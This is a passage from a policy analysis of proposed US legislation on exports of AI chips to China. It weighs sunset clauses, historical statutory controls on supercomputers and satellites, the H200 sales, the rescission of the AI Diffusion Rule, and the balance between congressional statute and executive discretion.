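| August 1994 to November 2000 | 6¼ years |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | 17 years |

These gaps add up to about 27 of the 39 years between the Act's passage and ECRA. Members of Congress tried to end them. George H. W. Bush refused to sign a renewal in 1990. In September 2001 the Senate passed a full replacement by 85 votes to 14, but the House never passed one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010) attributes the disagreement to disputes over foreign availability, the value of controls that allies do not share, the licensing process and the cost to the economy. Members who wanted looser controls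 and members who wanted tighter ones could each block a bill they disliked, knowing that the existing system would continue. The Service's earlier *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* listed leaving the president to rely on emergency authority as one of Congress's options.

The lapses did some harm to enforcement, because for much of this time IEEPA carried lower maximum fines and gave export agents fewer powers of their own. They did more harm to Congress, which kept receiving yearly reports largely because presidents chose to have officials follow the expired Act as far as the law allowed. Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015) still contains the one-year limit on foreign policy controls, 14 years after the Act behind it lapsed for the last time.

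Emergencies declared under IEEPA also expire after a year unless the president continues them. Each August from 2002 to 2017, presidents issued a short notice continuing the emergency declared over the lapse of the export control law.

ECRA has no expiry date, and none of the main chip bills would give it one. If a future Congress added one and ECRA lapsed, a president could probably use IEEPA again to keep the controls in force, but the conditions Congress had attached to them might not survive. A sunset on the underlying power is therefore a poor way to force a review of the chip limits.

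### The argument for expiry dates

The general argument for sunsets has four premises:

1. A rule that made sense when officials adopted it can become useless or harmful.
2. Without a deadline, officials and legislators tend to leave it in place.
3. A deadline makes them examine the evidence before they renew it.
4. If they fail to act, expiry does less damage than an outdated rule would.

Rules on AI chips go out of date because the chips become faster so quickly. A threshold that covers only the leading chips today will cover many ordinary ones within a few years. Chinese production, smuggling and rental also change what a limit can achieve.

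The claim about inertia fits Congress better than it fits BIS. A threshold written into statute could easily stay there for a decade, so a time limit on a statutory ban addresses a real problem. Inertia has hardly been a problem with BIS's own rules. BIS issued or rewrote major chip rules in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 without any deadline, and the usual complaint is that it changes them too often.

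Research on temporary legislation only partly supports the idea that deadlines lead lawmakers to examine a law. Jacob Gersen, a law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates are most useful when lawmakers face a new problem and expect to learn more about it soon, because they can act now and decide again with better information. AI chips fit that description well. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that lawmakers used expiry dates on tax breaks to make them look cheaper under budget rules, and that each renewal gave lawmakers another chance to collect contributions from the companies that benefited. Chip sales to China are worth billions of dollars, and Nvidia lobbied hard against a similar measure in 2025, so each renewal of a ban would probably prompt similar lobbying.

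American states have tested sunset laws on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies would close unless legislators renewed them, and most states copied it within five years. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, largely because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and has abolished or merged dozens of agencies. Its permanent commission has its own staff, investigates each agency and publishes recommendations before the legislature votes.

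Surveillance law supports the same conclusion. In 2001 Congress set 16 provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, but it then made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two. The main exception came in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of these provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress let the provision lapse briefly and then ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced a vote each time, but members changed the law substantially only when they had important new information. A sunset on a chip ban would work best with an effectiveness review that reached Congress well before the expiry date, but none of the three bans includes such a review.

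Whether expiry is less harmful than an outdated rule depends on what expires. If a licence requirement lapsed by accident, Nvidia could ship many of its best chips before Congress restored it, and the United States could not get them back. If a ban lapsed by accident, BIS could keep refusing licences until Congress restored the ban. A time limit is therefore much safer on a ban than on a licence requirement, as long as the executive can be trusted to decide licences carefully in the meantime.

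### When the review is late

If Congress enacted an 18-month ban and the China AI Power Report Act on the same day, the first report would be due after 180 days and the second a year later, on day 545. The ban would end around day 548. If the second report were even a week late, members would have to vote on renewal using a report about a year old. BIS's last annual report was at least two months late.

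Delay would also help the executive, which writes the report and regains its freedom to approve sales when the ban expires. An administration that wanted to sell Blackwell chips would have little reason to finish the report quickly, particularly if the findings were awkward.

Congress could reverse that incentive by keeping the ban in force until a set time after the report arrives. The AI OVERWATCH Act's separate freeze on H200-class sales, for example, lifts only 14 days after Commerce delivers its strategy. An administration that wanted the ban to last could then withhold the report, so a final cut-off date would still be useful. Giving the review to GAO would be simpler, because GAO gains nothing from delaying the report under either rule.

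### When Congress and the president disagree

A sunset clause also makes an export ban lapse unless Congress renews it. The ban's supporters must therefore pass it again, and a president who wants to allow sales can veto the renewal. Without a sunset clause, that president would have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban.

This could happen soon. From January, according to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, with a Republican president. If the ban ended in June 2028, the same Congress would have to renew it. Passing a bill would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or up to 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. An override is possible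 because the chip bills have had support from both parties, but many Republicans who back a ban now might not vote to override their own president.

Ending the ban in June would also be awkward, because export bills tend to pass as part of the yearly defence bill, which usually becomes law in December. The ban would expire midway between two of these bills, so supporters would have to renew it six months early, when it had been in force for only a year, or risk a gap of about six months. The two-year period in the earlier reports would have matched the defence bill's timetable.

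Under the 1979 Act's yearly renewals, the president could extend a control without Congress, so congressional deadlock alone would not have ended it. Deadlock would also end a reporting duty that Congress had to renew, probably without much notice, since few voters follow whether an agency still reports to Congress.

### When the buyer can wait

Chinese companies plan their purchases around the dates of export controls. They stockpiled foreign memory ahead of the US limits in late 2024, for example. A published expiry date gives them the opposite incentive, to put off purchases, because they know when they might be able to buy again.

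Chinese models are already some months behind, and a developer such as DeepSeek would fall much further back if it stopped training for 18 months while it waited. Most buyers would therefore use whatever chips they could get in the meantime, which might mostly be Chinese, rented or smuggled. Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, but has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

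The sunset date would have more influence on decisions that take years to pay off, such as rewriting software for Huawei's chips or signing a long supply contract. A company that expected to buy Blackwells in 2028 might do neither. This would be an advantage of a temporary ban for people who worry that controls build up Huawei, but a drawback for those who want to hold back Chinese AI, because buyers could save their money for a better chip. At the current rate of progress, the fastest Nvidia chip on sale after 18 months would be about twice as fast as the one the buyer originally wanted.

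The end of a licence requirement would make a Chinese company's purchase legal on a known day, whereas the end of a ban would still leave the purchase dependent on decisions by BIS and Beijing. A company might estimate a 60% chance that Congress lets the ban lapse and a 50% chance that BIS then grants a licence. That would give it a 30% chance of getting the chips, before considering whether Beijing would let them in. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwells, but he also reversed his government's position on the H20 within months. A Chinese company that delayed its plans because of either position would be taking a considerable risk.

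## Earlier statutory limits on supercomputers and satellites

In the late 1990s Congress used its annual defence bills to write export limits on powerful computers and commercial satellites into law, with no expiry dates. The 1997 computer law let the president raise the speed threshold for controlled computers after reporting to Congress, but the 1998 satellite law gave the president no way to loosen its limits. Opponents of the current chip bills cite the satellite law as a warning.

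### The 1997 law on computers

At the time, the US government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. An American company could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in those countries without a licence, but needed a licence to sell a military buyer one above 2,000 MTOPS.

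The system depended on exporters to tell the two kinds of buyer apart. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes 16 IBM computers that reportedly reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in breach of the rules, and a Sun Microsystems machine that was found at a Chinese military research institute.

Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 1998, which Bill Clinton signed in November 1997. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reproduces the text, which set out four steps for tier 3 sales:

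1. The exporter notified the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS.
2. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency within 24 hours.
3. If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Otherwise it could ship.
4. Commerce checked every computer after delivery and reported the results to Congress each year, explaining any check it had not made.

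The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US national security. The administration had wanted a wait of 30 to 60 days. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, predicted in 1997 that "the absurdity of this provision will become obvious within a short period of time". Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

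Sales grew much faster than Congress had reason to expect. Reinsch had testified in April 1997 that companies were exporting about two such computers a week. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 for tier 3 countries, or about 44 a week, according to GAO. China accounted for 1,924 of them.

Commerce could not keep up with the checks. GAO found that it reported 104 checks for fiscal 1998, all favourable, while another 286 computers still awaited one, nearly two-thirds of them in China. By January 2002 the backlog exceeded 700, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. Because inspectors had to check everything, the backlog included computers that had become too slow to need controls, and checking those had little value.

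### How the threshold rose

The table gives the speed above which a sale needed a licence. From 1996 the figures are for civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The waiting period delayed changes to the notice threshold, but the president could raise the licence threshold for civilian buyers at once. In August 2000, for example, Clinton immediately raised the licence threshold to 28,000 MTOPS, but exporters still had to give notice of sales above 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001. Until then, an agency could object to the sale of a 20,000 MTOPS computer and so force the exporter to seek a licence.

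Officials set the thresholds mainly by what manufacturers expected to sell. The July 1999 thresholds were 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 6,500 for military ones, slightly above the 12,251 and 6,250 expected of Intel's eight-processor and four-processor machines, due a year later. This was partly reasonable, because a limit that covers mass-market goods is very hard to enforce. By October 1999, single processors from AMD and Motorola already exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so a law aimed at supercomputers could require notice for a desktop machine.

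Congress had asked for more than a market forecast, and GAO found all four of the president's reports it reviewed inadequate. The July 1999 report discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry instead of assessing the effect on national security. It also implied more foreign competition than the government's own study had found.

The August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses, according to GAO. Defense officials had taken their material from a 1998 study because they lacked the resources for a new one. That study stated that it could not establish which countries were able to use the computers for which military purposes.

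The report used to justify raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS said that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce had not carried out a formal study of foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. There was also little sign of lost business. In 2001 exporters had filed only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce had approved all but one.

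The thresholds still rose, because the waiting period began when the president submitted a report, however poor it was. The shorter wait also made an outside audit less useful. GAO published its review of the 1999 report before the new notice threshold took effect, but its review of the last report appeared in August 2002, five months after the limit rose. GAO suggested that Congress forbid further increases until the executive branch complied fully with the reporting law.

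### Clusters and the new measure

In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters, groups of ordinary computers that work together on one problem, that reached about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In 2000 the president set the limit for single machines at 28,000 MTOPS without mentioning the 70,000 figure to Congress. GAO concluded that December that the controls were ineffective because a country could buy many uncontrolled computers and link them.

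Government experts disagreed about how good a substitute clusters were. Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that they did not match a purpose-built machine. The State Department thought clusters had made the controls unworkable. In 2002, GAO cited the difficulty of building clusters as an argument against raising the limit, which seems to conflict with its earlier conclusion. The two points can both be true if clusters reached high theoretical speeds but did less useful work.

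MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) was an inadequate measure of computer performance because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored memory delays and the links between machines. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments called it a poor benchmark, but Congress wrote it into law two years later. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the statute. In May 2003, the House rejected a repeal of the 1997 provisions by 217 votes to 207.

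The executive branch eventually replaced the measure without new legislation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted "adjusted peak performance", which the United States and 39 other countries had agreed on in December 2005. The formula multiplies a computer's speed on 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and officials considered them more useful for military work. The new limit was 0.75, which a non-vector system reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector system at about 0.83 trillion. The bureau chose this limit partly because Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

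The 1997 provisions remain law. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* still contained them in April 2026, including their references to MTOPS. Presidents kept sending the justification reports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security recorded one sent in June 2016. In 2017, Donald Trump assigned the writing of these reports to the Commerce Department.

### Satellites as munitions

The satellite law arose from a scandal over American companies' alleged help with Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite failed, a year after a similar loss. Later that year the Clinton administration moved commercial satellites from the State Department's Munitions List, which covers weapons and military equipment, to the Commerce Department's more flexible list. According to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020), the satellite makers Loral and Hughes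 allegedly helped the Chinese find the causes of the two failures without the required government approval, and the government fined both companies heavily. Members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles.

In 1998 Congress ordered all satellites and related parts back onto the Munitions List, effective March 1999, and took away the president's authority to remove them. The law covered sales to Britain as well as to China, and a European company that used an American part in its own satellite needed US permission to re-export it. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts as "ITAR-free", a reference to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the Munitions List.

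The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that by December 2000 some of the law's strongest supporters conceded that Congress might have gone too far. The change they were considering took effect 14 years later.

### The disputed loss of market share

American companies' share of the satellite market fell after 1999, but published estimates of the decline vary widely. A 2007 study by the Air Force and the Commerce Department put the share at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review reports a drop from 83% to 50%, and Breaking Defense cites a drop from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008.

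The cause of the American decline is harder to establish because the whole market was shrinking. World revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. Via Satellite (2000) attributed part of the American decline to the controls but said it might be impossible to determine how much. The dot-com crash then bankrupted several American satellite operators, which were natural customers for American manufacturers.

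Hoffner's best evidence against the usual account is that the American share had recovered to 69% by 2013, while the controls were still in force. He also points out that the industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The first ITAR-free satellite launched in April 2005, so ITAR-free satellites cannot explain the earlier fall. But buyers could still have switched to ordinary European satellites, and the American share in 2013 might have been even higher without the controls.

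Surveys provide more direct evidence of harm. In the 2007 study, companies attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to licensing problems. That was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of its total revenue. The companies had an interest in looser rules, so the figure may be too high. Even so, it is much lower than the trade association's estimate of $21 billion in lost manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009, after allowing for the longer period.

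Thales Alenia Space had abandoned its range of ITAR-free satellites by 2013. A State Department investigation also found that its most profitable model had contained American parts all along, because suppliers had failed to obtain licences.

### The ordered study and the reversal

In the defence act for fiscal 2010, Congress told the Defense and State departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the Munitions List. Their final report, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), appeared more than two years later and cost the Pentagon about $876,000.

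The departments found that most communications satellites, and remote sensing satellites below certain performance limits, were no longer critical to national security. Foreign companies sold equivalents under lighter rules, so the strict controls handicapped American manufacturers with "no noticeable benefit to national security". But the departments warned that these satellites could give a less experienced country basic military communications or jamming equipment. They wanted Commerce to keep controlling them, with easier terms for allies.

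The study also showed how a detailed statute can direct effort to the wrong place. For launches in Russia, the law required American companies to guard a table custom-made for the satellite, even after they had moved the satellite to the rocket. It did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers as they discussed modifying a Russian engine for an American rocket. The Pentagon could choose to monitor those talks, but it could not bill the companies for the monitoring.

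The departments recommended returning the decision to the president. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone could check their evidence on foreign suppliers against the market. The Space Review credits the study with starting that year's push for reform, and within weeks the House passed a defence bill with a relevant provision. The final defence act for fiscal 2013 restored the president's authority, and the new rules took effect in November 2014.

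Commercial satellites moved to Commerce's list, but Congress kept the ban on sending them or their American parts to China. Hoffner argues that keeping the ban made the reform politically possible.

### How closely AI chips match

The clearest similarity between AI chips and computers is rapid technical progress, because a fixed speed limit on AI chips would also soon cover ordinary models. The comparison is less exact for clustering. In 2000 a buyer could build a fast cluster from ordinary computers that no rule restricted. AI developers also link thousands of processors, but the best ones are the controlled chips. Chinese companies can use more of Huawei's slower chips instead. At an average of 0.58 H100-equivalents each, about 172,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips would match the arithmetic performance of 100,000 H100s, though they would need more networking equipment. Huawei is likely to make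 only about 1.5 million chips that year, so clustering can make up for slow chips but not for a shortage of them. Wherever slower chips are plentiful, a limit on the speed of each chip has the same weakness as MTOPS, which is an argument for also tracking total compute.

Foreign suppliers could replace American satellites much more easily than they can replace American AI chips. Europe had its own satellite factories and rockets. A company that designed a leading AI chip beyond the reach of US law would still need a factory to make it, and TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, falls under the foreign direct product rule. China's SMIC is the main alternative, but it cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. If SMIC overcame that obstacle, American AI chips would be much easier to replace, as American satellites were.

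The size of the Chinese market supports the critics' argument. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, 3% of its worldwide exports of such goods. They put licence applications for computer equipment, software and technology at only $35 million. Jensen Huang values the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion. American companies therefore have far more revenue to lose than they did in 2004, and Huawei has enough customers at home to pay for several generations of new chips.

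### Whether the satellite case supports the critics

Todd Tiahrt, who voted for the satellite law as a congressman, argues in Townhall that the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act would repeat its mistakes. He says the law gave foreign companies a reason to build products without American technology, and that officials could not correct it without another act of Congress.

His second point is well supported. The president had no power to loosen the satellite rules, and Congress took more than a decade to restore that power. But the AI OVERWATCH Act differs from the satellite law in the features that caused most of the harm.

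| | Computers, 1997 | Satellites, 1998 | AI OVERWATCH Act, April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations covered | About 50 countries | All countries | China and other countries of concern |
| Who can loosen the limit | The president, after a report and a wait | Only Congress | BIS, 24 months after Commerce delivers its strategy |
| Main substitute | Clusters of ordinary computers | European satellites | Huawei's chips, in limited numbers |

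Tiahrt's first point is weaker. Foreign companies tried to avoid American parts but largely failed, and the American market share recovered before the law changed. Congress relaxed the rules for friendly countries and kept the ban on China, so the reversal supports a narrower lesson than the one he draws. The satellite law is more like a worldwide licensing scheme, such as the AI Diffusion Rule, than a ban on selling the best chips to China.

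The satellite case is more relevant to the other two bills. The MATCH Act would pressure Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, which might respond by redesigning their machines to avoid American parts. Thales's experience suggests that this would be difficult but that companies will try it. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement could burden customers in friendly countries, as the satellite rules did, and give them a reason to prefer a supplier that doesn't track its chips. Few suppliers could now offer a comparable chip, so the risk depends mostly on how quickly Huawei and others catch up.

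## Statutory duties and executive discretion

American satellite makers waited more than a decade for Congress to loosen export limits that officials could have changed in weeks if the limits had not been set by statute. Supporters of the chip bills fear that a president could lift a useful control just as quickly. How tightly statute should bind the executive depends on whether keeping a bad control or lifting a good one is more likely, and which is harder to fix.

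### The case for discretion

In January 2026 White House adviser David Sacks shared a complaint on X that the AI OVERWATCH Act "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", with the comment "Correct", Roll Call reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also opposed new legislation in November, according to Stanciuc's *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (2026). "We have all the rules we need," he said. "We just need them enforced." A day later BIS released the remote access rule at the direction of Bessent's department and the National Security Council, so he presumably meant that the executive branch needed no new powers.

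The simplest argument for executive discretion is that it lets officials act quickly. BIS closed the A800 gap and restricted overseas rentals without waiting for a new law, although closing the gap took a year. But speed matters most when officials tighten a control, because the United States cannot recall exported chips. The chip bills mainly restrict the loosening of controls and would still let BIS tighten most limits quickly.

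A president might also need to loosen controls quickly. Khawam's claim that no plausible emergency would require exports of advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran may be too strong. In 2025 the administration lifted its limits on chip-design software to get Chinese rare earth magnets, and in a worse shortage a president might want to offer chips. A ban limited to the best chips would still leave the president software and many other goods to trade.

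Officials also have intelligence about buyers that most members of Congress never see, which is a good reason to let the executive decide individual licences. It is a weaker reason to let it set the general limits, since these depend largely on published chip specifications and the committees can receive classified briefings.

The argument also depends on presidents consulting the people who have the intelligence. Citing the New York Times, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote in a letter that Trump reversed the H20 policy during a meeting with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, without consulting the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration*, 2025).

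BIS's technical expertise is another reason to trust its judgement, but the agency may have less expertise than before. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) quotes the Democrat Sydney Kamlager-Dove as saying that losing career experts had "significantly undermined" the agency. This also weakens the case for statutory assessments and certifications, because BIS would need the same experts to write them.

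The argument closest to Sacks's complaint is that a president can offer to lift a control in a negotiation only if he has the power to lift it. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi said that Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the H20 limits as a "negotiating chip" in July 2025, and that this contradicted sworn testimony by the head of BIS. They objected that trading a security control for commercial benefits defeats its purpose. Such trades also make it harder to ask allies to give up sales, because the Dutch government could reasonably wonder why ASML should lose Chinese customers over a danger that Washington is willing to negotiate about.

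A statutory limit can also strengthen a negotiator's position. According to Eastland, the latest version of the MATCH Act gives American officials a period to negotiate with allies, then directs the administration to impose controls on the allies' companies. Dutch negotiators would know that refusing might not save ASML's sales. They might also resent the threat, and the Dutch government has already objected to the bill.

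The remaining argument is that officials can correct a mistake without a new law. Khawam points out that a ban reflects the threat at the time it is written and can survive through inertia after the threat has changed. He would prefer that Congress receive notice of exports of the most advanced chips and review them, as it does for arms sales. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act partly meets this objection by letting officials change its thresholds after a fixed period, but only with agreement among several agencies and a finding that the change would not harm national security.

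Industry groups mostly accept some controls but oppose new mandates. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology trade group, argues that BIS has enough authority and that Congress should give it more money, technical experts and better enforcement tools. More money would help BIS catch smugglers, but it would not have stopped the H200 sales, which BIS approved under its own rules.

The industry's technical objections may also be weakening. Tiahrt cites the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the security mechanisms in the Chip Security Act are "potentially infeasible". Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors.

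### The case for statute

House Foreign Affairs chair Brian Mast compares AI chips to weapons. Congress has reviewed major arms sales since 1976, and in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), he argues that "technologies that shift military power require congressional oversight". The comparison is limited because governments buy most major weapons, while Chinese internet companies buy AI chips mainly for commercial services. A missile's purpose is also easier to judge than a processor's.

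Mast adds that his bill writes security requirements from Commerce's own H200 rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). If the administration believes in those requirements, the law should have little effect on it beyond removing its freedom to drop them later.

Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to set AI export policy through legislation rather than leave it to talks with China that include technology executives. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) also quotes a White House spokesperson's reply that the Biden administration "freely let critical technologies flow overseas". The Biden administration did allow sales of the H800 for a year. But if presidents of both parties have allowed too many exports, that supports Warren's argument for statutory limits.

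Legislation would not remove corporate influence. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at a hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his GAIN AI Act. But a company has to persuade many more people in Congress than in the White House, and members usually have to vote in public.

Banks and Warren issued a joint statement in November urging Congress to "cut off the various pathways" through which China gets advanced chips, according to The Korea Times. Banks belongs to Trump's party, and the statute would mainly bind Trump to the position he already states on Blackwell chips.

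Supporters also say that companies need stable rules. Mayer Brown reports that Matt Pottinger asked Congress for "durable guardrails". Unstable rules can be expensive. After the government imposed a licence requirement for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government allowed sales again that summer.

Nvidia still opposes the bills, presumably because it prefers a chance of sales to a certain ban. Only some of the bills would make the rules more stable. A ban with fixed thresholds would, but the SCALE Act's ceiling could change every year, and each H200 sale under the AI OVERWATCH Act would depend on a new certification.

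Congress has a strong constitutional case for regulating chip exports by statute. The Constitution gives it the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and Khawam notes that it has passed four comprehensive laws on exports of goods with civilian and military uses since 1949. BIS has its power over chips because Congress delegated it. The objection that the AI OVERWATCH Act intrudes on the president's foreign affairs powers is therefore weak, but this does not show that Congress would use its power well. Darrell Issa suggested moving the Act's review to the start of the application process so that it would cause less delay.

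### The H200 sales and the 25% payment

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the US government would receive 25% of the revenue. Meeks and Gabe Amo, a fellow Democrat, objected that ECRA forbids fees for export licences and that the payment would give officials a reason to approve too many sales. Amo's office published their letter in *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

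The administration avoided charging a licence fee by imposing a tariff. According to Mayer Brown, the tariff covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets these criteria, and a separate range covers AMD's MI325X. An American laboratory must test the chips before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the United States, where they incur the tariff.

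A court might still decide that this is in substance a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. The companies that pay have the clearest right to sue, but they may be unwilling to challenge the terms because they want the sales.

If the 880,000 chips that BIS approved had sold for an assumed $25,000 each, the payment to the government would have been about $5.5 billion. If the Treasury expected that money, it might well press for more approvals.

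The administration's reasons for the sales also conflict. Some Republicans argued that the sales would keep China reliant on a second-tier American chip, while Democrats said that Trump was using them as leverage in trade talks, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Allowing the sales is not a concession if Chinese reliance on the H200 benefits the United States, but if it is one, the United States should get something in return that justifies the harm to its security.

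China's government discouraged companies from buying H200s. In January customs reportedly stopped clearing the chips, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. Nvidia later reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter. The approvals have therefore done little damage so far, largely because of Beijing's decisions, which Washington could not have relied on.

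The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have given two committees the buyers' names before BIS approved AI chip sales to China. Trump could still have allowed the sales if BIS made the required certifications. The SCALE Act would have blocked the sales regardless of what China offered in return.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. One version of the press release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while another said it had "initiated" one. Nvidia welcomed the decision and described the rule as "revoked", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The rule legally remained in force until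 BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a faster procedure to reject them. It defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement that applies generally, concerns the future and sets or interprets policy.

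Commerce replied that it had only begun the rescission process and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. GAO agreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it found that the order not to enforce was final, because it applied to every company and no further step was pending. Commerce therefore had to submit the order to Congress.

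GAO distinguished between delaying penalties and suspending obligations. In 2023 the Education Department gave student borrowers a year in which it would not report missed payments to credit agencies. GAO had exempted that policy because borrowers still owed the money. Commerce, by contrast, had in practice suspended the duty to get a licence. Commerce had also told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made the order hard to describe as an internal matter.

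GAO cannot force an agency to follow its decision, and the Congressional Review Act bars most lawsuits over compliance. But in practice, the Senate starts the period for a fast-track vote when such a decision is published in the Congressional Record. Warren had the GAO decision printed there on 18 May 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Rejecting the policy would still have required Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

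Non-enforcement also left companies at legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury warned that ECRA allows five years to bring a case, so a company that relied on the press release in June 2025 might have faced prosecution until June 2030, under a different president. The company could have argued that the government had misled it, but only in court. The formal rescission removed this risk for new exports, but probably not for all past ones.

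The episode provides some support for discretion, since a new administration thought a worldwide scheme harmful and stopped it before most of the duties began. But ECRA exempts BIS from the usual public consultation, so BIS could probably have repealed the rule almost as quickly by publishing a short regulation. Instead, it chose a method that avoided notifying Congress and left the law unclear for 18 months.

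Confusion over related controls also persisted. On 31 May 2026 Commerce issued guidance that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a licence. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours strict controls, took the guidance as a sign that American firms had been making such sales illegally.

A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In January 2025 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law against TikTok, although the Supreme Court had just upheld it. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores for several weeks, until the attorney general assured them that they would not face penalties. A statutory chip ban might likewise make exporters wary even if the president declined to enforce it.

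### Why one committee cannot veto a change

Congress used to write laws that let one chamber, or even one committee, cancel an executive decision. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. The House then voted to deport him, using a provision of this kind in immigration law.

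The court ruled that the vote was an act of legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights. Both chambers therefore had to pass the measure and present it to the president. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress would now have to choose between delegating too little power and losing control of what it delegated.

The SCALE Act would let a single congressional committee block changes to the metrics that officials use to compare chips. Because a change of metric could decide whether Nvidia may sell a chip, a court would almost certainly hold the clause invalid. The court would probably keep the rest of the Act, so officials could change the metrics over the committee's objection, which the drafters wanted to prevent.

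Congress could instead require officials to send it a proposed change and wait, say, 60 days before putting the change into effect. *Chadha* allows this because Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to stop the change. Committees can also exert informal pressure. According to Khawam, the State Department usually delays an arms sale when a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold" on it. These holds have no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed one on $8 billion of sales to Israel.

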